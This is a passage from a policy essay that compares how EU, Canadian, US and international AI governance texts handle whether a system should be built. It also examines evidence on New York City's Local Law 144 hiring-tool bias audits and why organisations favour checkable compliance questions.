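It also reduced what providers must register. A provider may conclude that a system serving a purpose listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still enter the system in a public EU database and keep a written assessment, which authorities can request. The entry shows which exemption the provider relies on, but it no longer has to include a short summary of the provider's reasons or a list of the countries where the system is on sale.

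### The assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 comes closer to the foundational question than the provider's duties do. It requires some deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. *Recital 96*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. The benefits office would therefore have to write an assessment, while a supermarket chain that used HireVue's software to choose shop staff would not.

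The Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the text of *Article 27*, under which a deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

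This list covers who bears the harm, one of the five parts of the foundational question. It does not require the benefits office to explain why it needs the model or to compare the model with random checks or extra caseworkers. The deployer sends the results of the assessment to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval before using the system. In similar cases, the deployer can reuse an earlier assessment or use one from the provider. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) concludes that the law implements the assessment of effects on rights only indirectly.

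*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) is more favourable to Article 27, treating it as a useful model in which an organisation reconsiders using a system if it cannot control the risks. It also warns against letting the assessment become a one-off compliance document, and recommends that organisations identify alternatives and exit options before deployment. Article 27 mentions neither, so following this recommendation would mean going beyond the law.

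The Omnibus left the six items unchanged. To save work, it allowed deployers to copy in relevant parts of an assessment they have already made under data protection law, or to refer to it, and required the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to provide for this in its template. This could also bring the question of necessity into the new assessment, because data protection law does require an organisation to consider it.

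### Necessity under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, applies to AI systems that process personal data. An organisation must have a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose for the processing, and a legal basis. A public body's legal basis is usually legislation, which must serve a public interest and be proportionate to its aim. A legislature should therefore already have considered whether, for example, a benefits office may process data to detect fraud, although it may have done so in an old, general statute with no provisions on predictive models.

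Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. The organisation must assess "the necessity and proportionality of the processing operations in relation to the purposes". To assess necessity, it must ask whether less intrusive means could achieve the purpose. The benefits office would have to explain why it needs to profile 100,000 claimants when it could follow up tip-offs or compare a few official records. To assess proportionality, it must ask whether the gain is worth the intrusion, which is what people disagree about in the case of the 4,950 innocent people the model flags.

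Training a model on personal data counts as processing under the GDPR, so the developer must finish any required data protection impact assessment before training starts. Under the AI Act, the developer has to finish the conformity assessment only before the system goes on sale or into use.

Under Article 36 of the GDPR, an organisation that finds a high risk it cannot reduce must consult the data protection regulator before it begins processing. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take another six for a complex case. It can also ban the processing. For systems that are not on the AI Act's banned list, this is the closest EU law comes to requiring advance permission.

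The procedure has two weaknesses. The organisation writes the assessment and decides how much risk remains, so it never has to consult the regulator if it takes a generous view of its safeguards. Whether a system counts as necessary also depends on how the organisation describes its purpose. An employer has many alternatives to video software if its purpose is "to choose good staff", but almost none if its purpose is "to rank applicants by their recorded answers".

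### Rules for government departments

Canada asks about alternatives more directly. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a long online questionnaire, when they begin designing a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. They must complete it again before the system goes into use, and publish the results.

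On the form, officials must explain why they want to automate the decision, what needs the system will meet and what would happen if they did not deploy it. They must also state whether they considered non-automated processes and, if so, why they preferred automation. A benefits office would have to write down this comparison, which Article 27 does not require.

The questionnaire's score places the system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and more human involvement in decisions. No score prohibits a system, and a department that considered no alternatives can still proceed. But the few systems that reach the highest level need approval from Canada's Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, before they can operate, so elected politicians have some of the authority over them.

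In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets rules for their use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, whose title begins *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, directs agencies to remove barriers to adoption. The rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on the public and its costs. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must accept the risk in writing.

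An agency has to stop using a high-impact system that does not meet these minimum practices, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if compliance would seriously obstruct critical operations. The March 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced had a plainer rule about whether to proceed: an agency should not use a system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks. A new administration replaced it after about a year, which shows how easily a government can rewrite a test that exists only in executive guidance.

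### Voluntary frameworks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the map function, an organisation studies a system's purpose, setting, benefits and costs. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system.

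The issue comes up again in the first provision of the manage function, under which the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". Under a later provision, it takes account of viable non-AI alternatives. If the risk is unacceptable, the organisation should stop development and deployment safely until it can manage the risk.

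NIST's framework, one of the best-known technical frameworks, clearly includes the option not to build, so critics who say that risk management never does are wrong about this text. However, the framework is voluntary, and NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A benefits office could follow every step and still proceed with the fraud model, and NIST could not object.

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, publish standards that companies adopt by choice or because customers expect it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, and outside certifiers can check whether an organisation meets them. The organisation must have a process for assessing how its AI systems affect people and society. The accompanying guidance suggests that it record why it is developing a system. A customer's request would be an acceptable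 reason, and the guidance also lists a business case and government policy.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives more detailed advice on impact assessments, including how to cover intended uses, foreseeable misuse, benefits and harms. It suggests that organisations set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, which a company could use to record what it refuses to build. But each company decides what its thresholds are, and certifiers can't enforce the standard because it is only guidance.

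### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drafted an assessment method for it in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). They proposed a preliminary risk analysis, consultation with the people affected, an impact assessment and a documented argument that the system meets its goals. The method included asking whether building an AI system was the right approach.

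The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) keeps the question of whether a system should be built. It contains the method that the organisation's Committee of Ministers approved in February 2025, and supporting materials from a year later. The method's first step, a context-based risk analysis, ends in a triage, where users make an initial determination of whether anyone should develop or deploy the system. They compare its benefits with its risks and consider whether its use is incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If they decide against the system, they can skip the remaining steps.

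A list of "zero questions" helps with the decision. One is whether existing technologies and processes would solve the problem better, especially given the extra risk that AI would add. The others concern whether the system will meet the deployer's needs and affect groups equitably, whether the data are good enough, whether there are enough people and money to manage the risks, and how somebody might misuse the system.

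Together, the triage and the zero questions cover purpose, effectiveness, alternatives and the distribution of harm, which are four of the five parts of the foundational question. For the benefits office, the comparison with human rights would allow an objection to predictive suspicion itself, an objection that Article 9 of the AI Act appears to exclude. The comparison with existing processes would require looking at ordinary fraud checks.

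The method's main weakness is its lack of authority. It is not legally binding, and users may adopt only the parts they like. Public authorities or the project team decide how to weigh the risks, and the project team may have an interest in continuing. Users also decide whether to consult affected people, and any consultation normally comes after the triage. Claimants might therefore have no say until the office had already decided to go ahead with the fraud model.

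The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires each country that joins to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty lets each country decide whether to impose one.

### The texts compared

| Text | Purpose | Necessity and alternatives | Who answers | Effect of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
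| AI Act, banned practices | Legislators rejected it | No separate test | Parliament and Council | No sale or use in the EU |
| AI Act, risk management and conformity | Provider chooses it | Not required | Provider, sometimes with a notified body | No sale until the system conforms |
| AI Act, fundamental rights assessment | Deployer describes the use | Not required | Deployer | None automatically |
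| GDPR impact assessment | Must be legitimate | Necessity and proportionality | Organisation, then the regulator if high risk remains | Regulator can ban the processing |
| Canada's assessment | Reasons for automating | Non-automated processes | Department, with ministers at the highest level | Stricter duties; ministers can withhold approval |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Purpose and expected benefit | Costs | Agency | Agency must stop a use that fails the minimum practices, unless it grants a waiver |
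| NIST framework | Yes | Viable non-AI alternatives | Organisation | Advice to stop |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Guidance suggests recording the reason | Left to the organisation | Organisation | No set effect on the project |
| HUDERIA | Yes, including compatibility with human rights | Existing technologies and processes | Authorities or project team | Advice not to proceed |

The claim that compliance leaves out whether a system should be built is right about the AI Act's conformity procedure and mostly right about Article 27. The Act presumes that a system not on its banned list may proceed if it conforms. But the claim is wrong about AI governance in general, because the GDPR and the frameworks from Canada, NIST and the Council of Europe all cover necessity or alternatives.

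NIST and the Council of Europe state most plainly that not building a system is an option, but they cannot make anyone follow their advice. The AI Act can keep a product off the market, but a provider can complete the Act's conformity procedure without considering whether to build the product. The GDPR and the Canadian directive include both that question and some power to refuse a system, though the organisation that wants the system answers the question first.

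A question on a form is weak evidence that anyone took it seriously. A Canadian official could write one sentence about non-automated alternatives after the department had already chosen a vendor, while a company that has to follow only Article 9 may spend months arguing about whether to build. Completed assessments would be better evidence than blank forms. Canada publishes them, so a researcher could count how many departments reported considering an alternative. Counting the departments that chose an alternative would be harder, because a department that drops a system before launch may never publish an assessment of it.

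## What New York's hiring-audit law produced

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented case of a compulsory AI audit. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Employers must publish the results, so researchers can compare what the law requires with what companies did.

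### What the audit measures

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results. Ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. These duties apply to the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, mainly because the city has no jurisdiction over vendors based elsewhere.

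The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the men's impact ratio is 1.0 and the women's is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

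The 0.8 threshold in American hiring guidelines is known as the four-fifths rule. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78 and the employer might have had to justify its method to a regulator. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Under this law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

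The required audit does not test whether the tool predicts job performance. The law covers software meant to make such predictions, since the guidance mentions tools that assess a candidate's "likelihood of success", but the auditor only has to compare the rates at which a tool favours different groups. The audit therefore covers only one of the five parts of the foundational question, who bears the harm, and only for sex, race and ethnicity, not for age or disability.

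Candidates have little power to refuse an automated hiring tool. DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), tells employers that people may opt out by requesting a different selection process. The city's guidance is narrower and requires the notice to explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as disability law. Anyone else who objects to the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying.

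### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for the required documents in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

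These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. If the students found no audit, the employer might not use a hiring tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or lawfully posted nothing.

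The definition of a covered tool causes much of the uncertainty. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software but only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers who replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

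The published results were very favourable. The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers with worse results kept them private. Auditors had told a companion research team that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding poor results would be rational because a low ratio is useful evidence for a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the city's fines, which the researchers put at no more than $547,500 a year.

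### What the published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report a longer search that found more audits. By November 2024 they had collected 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, often with automated features, though much of it may fall outside the law's definition.

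In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is a share of audits, while the earlier nine out of 386 is a share of ratios. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would include at least one. The two studies' results are therefore closer than they look. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by sex alone.

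Many of the ratios are also unreliable, because applicants often do not state their race or sex. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 people applied without giving their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20 women, the ratio would rise to 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds of this kind for the real audits, 83% of which lacked data on some applicants. On the worst assumption, which they accept is unlikely to hold, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

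Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The city allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and sets no requirements for it. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in some of these the auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores provide almost no evidence of how the tool treats people.

When an audit uses real records, the law lets the auditor pool them across employers that use the same tool, even if those employers hire for different jobs. A first-time user may rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on HireVue tools that seemed to contain results from the same underlying analyses. A reader cannot learn from such a report how one company's hiring works. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That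 doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

The measure for scoring tools, which compares the share of each group scoring above the median, adds to the problem because few employers set their cutoff there. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of the women's interview rate to the men's is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. The employer could publish the first figure and comply with the law.

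Companies still advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A job seeker could easily take such a statement to mean that the tool is sound, although the auditor had never examined whether it works.

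### How the law became so narrow

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists and read the 46 public comments on the last round of the city's draft rules. Vendors and hiring platforms called the law too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist", predicting that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the words. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

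The groups that wanted a tougher law disagreed about whether the city should revise this one or scrap it. One local coalition opposed it because it covered hiring and promotion but not software that assigns work or disciplines employees. Few of the comments came from labour unions, whose members are subject to such software.

After the law took effect, auditors struggled to get data. The law imposes duties only on employers, but vendors often hold the records, and some withheld them to protect trade secrets or personal information. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female, although the city forbids auditors to use inferred data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that cheating would be simple because "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The city relies on auditors' honesty, since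 it does not license them or keep a list of approved ones.

One interviewee said clients also wanted to know whether an audit was worth paying for. Several auditors sold other services, such as preparing companies for an audit or advising them on responsible AI, and two said this was more lucrative than helping with the audit itself. The customers in the market the law created were companies, not job applicants. One interviewee said it was not the firm's job to satisfy candidates' needs at the same time as the client's.

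### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and conducted the HireVue audits with the repeated results.

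The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations, but the count leaves out employers that should have posted an audit and did not.

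The department relied mainly on complaints, but its complaint system barely worked. When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline with made-up complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working hotline would have missed many problems, because rejected applicants usually don't know that software was involved.

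The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, agreeing, among other things, to review published audits more carefully. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. Wright and colleagues had written in 2024 that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the state's auditors concluded it had such powers and rarely used them.

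Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took charge of the department in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, he has more money and staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), a report on an October City Council hearing, also describes a strategy of enforcing existing laws more firmly.

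Stricter enforcement would lead more employers to publish audits, and probably more honest ones, but it would not change what the auditors examine. Even if every covered employer in New York had posted a flawless report in 2023, each could have kept using a tool that predicts nothing. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. The Council may learn more from this study, which could at least supply evidence about whether employers should use such tools.

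### Employers who stopped using the tools

The law did lead some employers to stop using their hiring software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it complied by not using hiring tools for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, said people had told him they were dropping AI processes. The city had not yet brought any enforcement action at that point.

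This is evidence against the crowding-out claim, which predicts that compliance work makes abandonment less likely. Wright and colleagues hope that the law will do most of its good by making employers consider whether their tools are "even necessary". Some of the auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues saw a similar effect. One said that having a document about an AI system helped a client's staff understand that they could have a say in how the company used AI. Auditors who sell advice have a reason to call it valuable, but it is plausible that people argue more about a system once they know it exists.

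The evidence is still only one survey reply and some second-hand accounts, and nobody has counted the employers that stopped using the tools. The company that kept its tools for jobs outside New York avoided a local cost and had evidently not concluded that the tools were worthless or wrong. Employers that drop tools because audits are expensive will drop useful ones along with bad ones, which Schulman's clients feared. Some of those clients worked in private equity and investment banking, where firms have often recruited through alumni networks and word of mouth, and they had hoped software would bring them more diverse candidates.

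In principle, researchers could properly test the crowding-out claim by comparing employers in New York City with similar employers just outside it, which have no audit duty. But no register lists who uses these tools, and researchers cannot reconstruct one from published audits, because an employer that has published no audit may still use a tool (the problem of null compliance).

It is also unclear from the law's record what the Council would have done otherwise. The critics' argument would be stronger if a ban on hiring software, or a requirement to get approval first, had been close to passing in 2021 and had lost support because an audit seemed to be enough. The comments that Groves and colleagues read show that some groups wanted more, but not that they could have won. The alternative might have been no law at all, in which case even the 116 audits would not have been available to criticise.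 The Council also remained free to ban other uses of algorithms, and WilmerHale reports that it has since passed a prohibition on personalized pricing, in which a seller uses data about customers to set what each one pays.

### Whether a better law would ask more

Defenders of auditing blame these failures on weak drafting and enforcement. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to the first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but has to come before the better ones. Many of the defects have obvious remedies. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool, along with a public archive of audits, better access for auditors and clear rules for turning numbers into a verdict. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result,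 and suggest a minimum impact ratio.

If the law set a minimum result, a tool that fell below it could be kept out of use. The Council could also require evidence that a tool predicts job performance, which would settle whether it works. New York's experience therefore discredits a requirement to measure one thing and publish it, with no consequence for a bad result, but the defenders are right that it does not discredit auditing in general.

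Their reply is weaker as a prediction of how legislators will behave. The phrase that let so many employers exempt themselves was kept after civil society groups had warned about it and industry had asked for it to stay. Companies facing a stronger bill would have more reason to lobby, and the result could again be symbolic compliance, in which companies produce documents that signal obedience without achieving the law's aim. Gerchick and colleagues concede that even their full list of reforms would probably not be enough to make audits effective.

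Wright and colleagues suggest that employers also report on how applicants fare when people judge them instead of software. This would bring the audit closer to the question of whether to use a tool. At present, a candidate who reads that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 cannot find out whether the company's own recruiters do better or worse.

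## Why organisations favour questions that can be checked

Employers in New York calculated impact ratios because a law required it. But organisations often prefer questions they can answer by counting even without a legal requirement, and scholars of accounting and law had offered explanations for this long before anyone audited an algorithm.

### Theories from accounting and law

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, published *The Audit Society* in 1997, when auditing was spreading from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't watch a hospital treat every patient, so she checks whether it has a system of records and controls and whether the system works as described. To pass, the hospital must produce things she can inspect, so it sets targets, keeps files and appoints people to manage them. Power described two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling,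 a separate office deals with the auditor while everyone else carries on as before. In colonisation, staff adopt the audit's values and judge their own work by what an auditor can see.

The crowding-out claim depends on whether compliance work stays decoupled from the rest of a company or colonises it. A decoupled compliance office costs money, but managers and engineers remain as free to question a project as before. Colonisation is the greater threat, because people may come to believe that a system with good scores needs no further justification.

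Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied how employers responded after Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964. The statute did not spell out what employers had to do. They wrote policies, set up grievance procedures and opened equal-opportunity offices, and their personnel managers and lawyers presented these measures as what the law required. Judges began to accept the measures as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that a law gets its content from the organisations it is supposed to govern. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such measures.

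The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied her theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Privacy laws contain broad phrases such as "privacy by design", and companies give these phrases meaning through assessments, training sessions and audit trails. Julie Cohen and Waldman later used the term "regulatory managerialism" for a wider pattern in which regulators adopt corporate management methods, such as metrics, risk assessments and outsourced monitoring. A regulator who works this way is more likely to ask whether a company manages an activity well than whether the activity should continue.

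Under the EU AI Act, providers must judge for themselves whether a high-risk system's remaining risk is "acceptable". Edelman's theory predicts that companies will settle on a common form for recording this judgement, and that courts will eventually treat a completed form as proof that the company made the judgement properly.

### What ethics toolkits ask people to do

An AI ethics toolkit is a collection of code, checklists or exercises for people who want to build AI responsibly. For *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Wong, Madaio and Merrill looked for toolkits in 2021 by checking earlier surveys and searching the web as a practitioner would. They selected 27 of 57 candidates, choosing toolkits that varied in origin and format and seemed to have real users. Technology companies had written or co-written 16 of the 27.

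Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for developers and data scientists. According to its documentation, one would rate a model as fair if all its fairness metrics were fair. Many recommended talking to people outside the company, but gave little help finding them and described them mainly as sources of information, with no power over the design. Several also assumed that a developer who noticed a problem could change the project. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO encouraged any team member to raise a "Pause flag" if a feature did not feel human-centred. Raising the flag could start a discussion about whether to build the feature, but it gave a junior designer no power over a manager who wanted to continue. Only one toolkit, Design Ethically, included resources for workplace organising.

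Wong and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so their counts don't describe toolkits in general. A toolkit's contents are also weak evidence of what its users do, since someone who runs a bias test might also argue about the system's purpose. But the study does show that a conscientious engineer searching for help in 2021 was likely to find mostly software for improving a model she was already building.

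### Reviews that start after the contract or the launch date

Most American cities buy their AI. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities, five of which could not develop AI themselves. The cities bought AI under rules that also cover pencils and school buses. In a full competitive purchase, a department first writes down what it needs, so it settles the software's purpose before any vendor bids. Staff then score the bids. In one city, evaluators gave each vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the qualifications of its project team. Technical reviewers usually checked security, ease of use and whether the software would work with the city's other systems. Reviewers who rely on those checks are assuming that the product does its job, which is reasonable for a payroll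 program but not for one sold as a way to predict people's behaviour.

When a vendor kept a system behind a paywall, the cities also had to sign a contract to pay for it before they could test it. They seldom renegotiated. Once harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

Many purchases skipped these steps. Employees in some cities could buy cheap software with a government payment card, or use a free service such as ChatGPT, without telling anyone. Compliance work can't explain why the foundational question was neglected in those cases, because no compliance work was done.

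Technology companies have a similar problem with timing. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers at such companies. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, and one interviewee wondered why they came "so late in the game". Any large change would then delay the launch, and company leaders set launch dates with investors in mind. The interviewees had better experiences when they saw a product at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still change its direction.

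Detroit's police department, for example, signed a contract for face recognition software in 2017 without public input or the City Council's approval. Residents argued against the technology before the council in 2020, but by then the council was voting on whether to extend a contract for a system already in use.

### Staff who can advise but not cancel

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed found most coworkers friendly and willing to help, but usually could not order a product team to do anything, so they relied on persuasion. One interviewee, called Kate in the study, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and told them she was there to help make a better product. This approach wins cooperation, but it is hard to use when the best advice is to drop the product.

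Multiple interviewees brought up an ethics problem that a company could solve only by not using AI for the feature. These employees had asked whether the AI system should be built and concluded that it should not. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Another interviewee left his company partly because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it.

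Frequent reorganisations made persuasion even harder. One intern had three bosses in three months, and staff who had spent time building relationships with a product team could suddenly lose them. Outside reviewers also struggle to persuade organisations. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the client did not carry out.

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed industry practitioners about which company structures support responsible AI work and which hinder it. Wong and colleagues summarise the problems Rakova's team identified as misaligned incentives and a lack of accountability structures.

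Senior officials in public agencies have more power to refuse. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people at three American agencies, including six leaders and six researchers or developers. One agency built a tool to score the risk that a child was being mistreated, but never deployed it because a director objected. The director, who was from a minority group, had been a teenage parent whose family came to the attention of child services, and doubted that the tool would have helped them. A manager of the developers thought the director was mistaken, because the tool would have rated the family as very low risk. That is a good answer to a worry about accuracy, but it doesn't address whether an agency should score families at all.

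Frontline workers at these agencies had less influence. They tested tools late in development and had no say in what the model would predict. One suspected that colleagues were piloting a tool half-heartedly, perhaps because they lacked time or feared offending the developers. Managers tended to attribute objections to a poor understanding of the technology and tried to "convince" the objectors. The workers had other complaints, such as the extra data entry a model would require. When managers treat an objection as a misunderstanding, they respond with training and leave the plan unchanged. Some of the same researchers later produced the Situate AI Guidebook, which prompts agencies to discuss whether a tool should be built before they start work on it.

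### Products that arrive finished

When an agency buys a system, the vendor has already decided that it should exist. The buyer can still refuse it, but often lacks the information to do so with confidence. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, vendors refused to tell cities how accurate their models were for different demographic groups, or whether they would train models on the cities' data. Many said the information was proprietary. At one agency in the study by Kawakami and colleagues, a city council member noticed that software for assessing roads was steering investment towards some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. The vendor would not explain why. An official there reported hearing directly from companies that "it is not profitable to be ethical".

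Salespeople also influence which questions a buyer thinks to ask. One city bought a chatbot without considering that it might give residents false information, and the city and the vendor never discussed it.

Vendors add some AI to software that a city already uses, so the city never decides whether to buy it. One city stopped paying for the video service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others could not switch off AI features in software they depended on. A city's refusal also has limited effect, since a vendor that dislikes its conditions can sell to another city.

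### Who pays the auditor

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports faults that engineers can repair may get further work checking the repairs, while one who concludes that the product should not exist will probably lose the client. An auditor who also sells advice, as several in New York did, risks losing that business too.

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports an experiment there by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below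 the legal limit when the true level was higher. With the changes, auditors reported more truthfully and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays the auditors. It still suggests that auditors would be more honest about AI if companies did not select them. But no measurement can settle whether a benefits office should profile its claimants, the way a second reading can settle the level of emissions. Independent payment would make auditors' answers more reliable, but it would not change what clients or laws require them to examine.

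Checking AI systems has become an industry. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, a 2024 report from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in the United Kingdom. The department uses the term to mean measuring and communicating whether systems are trustworthy. These firms gain from laws that require more checking, but they have little commercial reason to support a ban, which would leave them with nothing to check.

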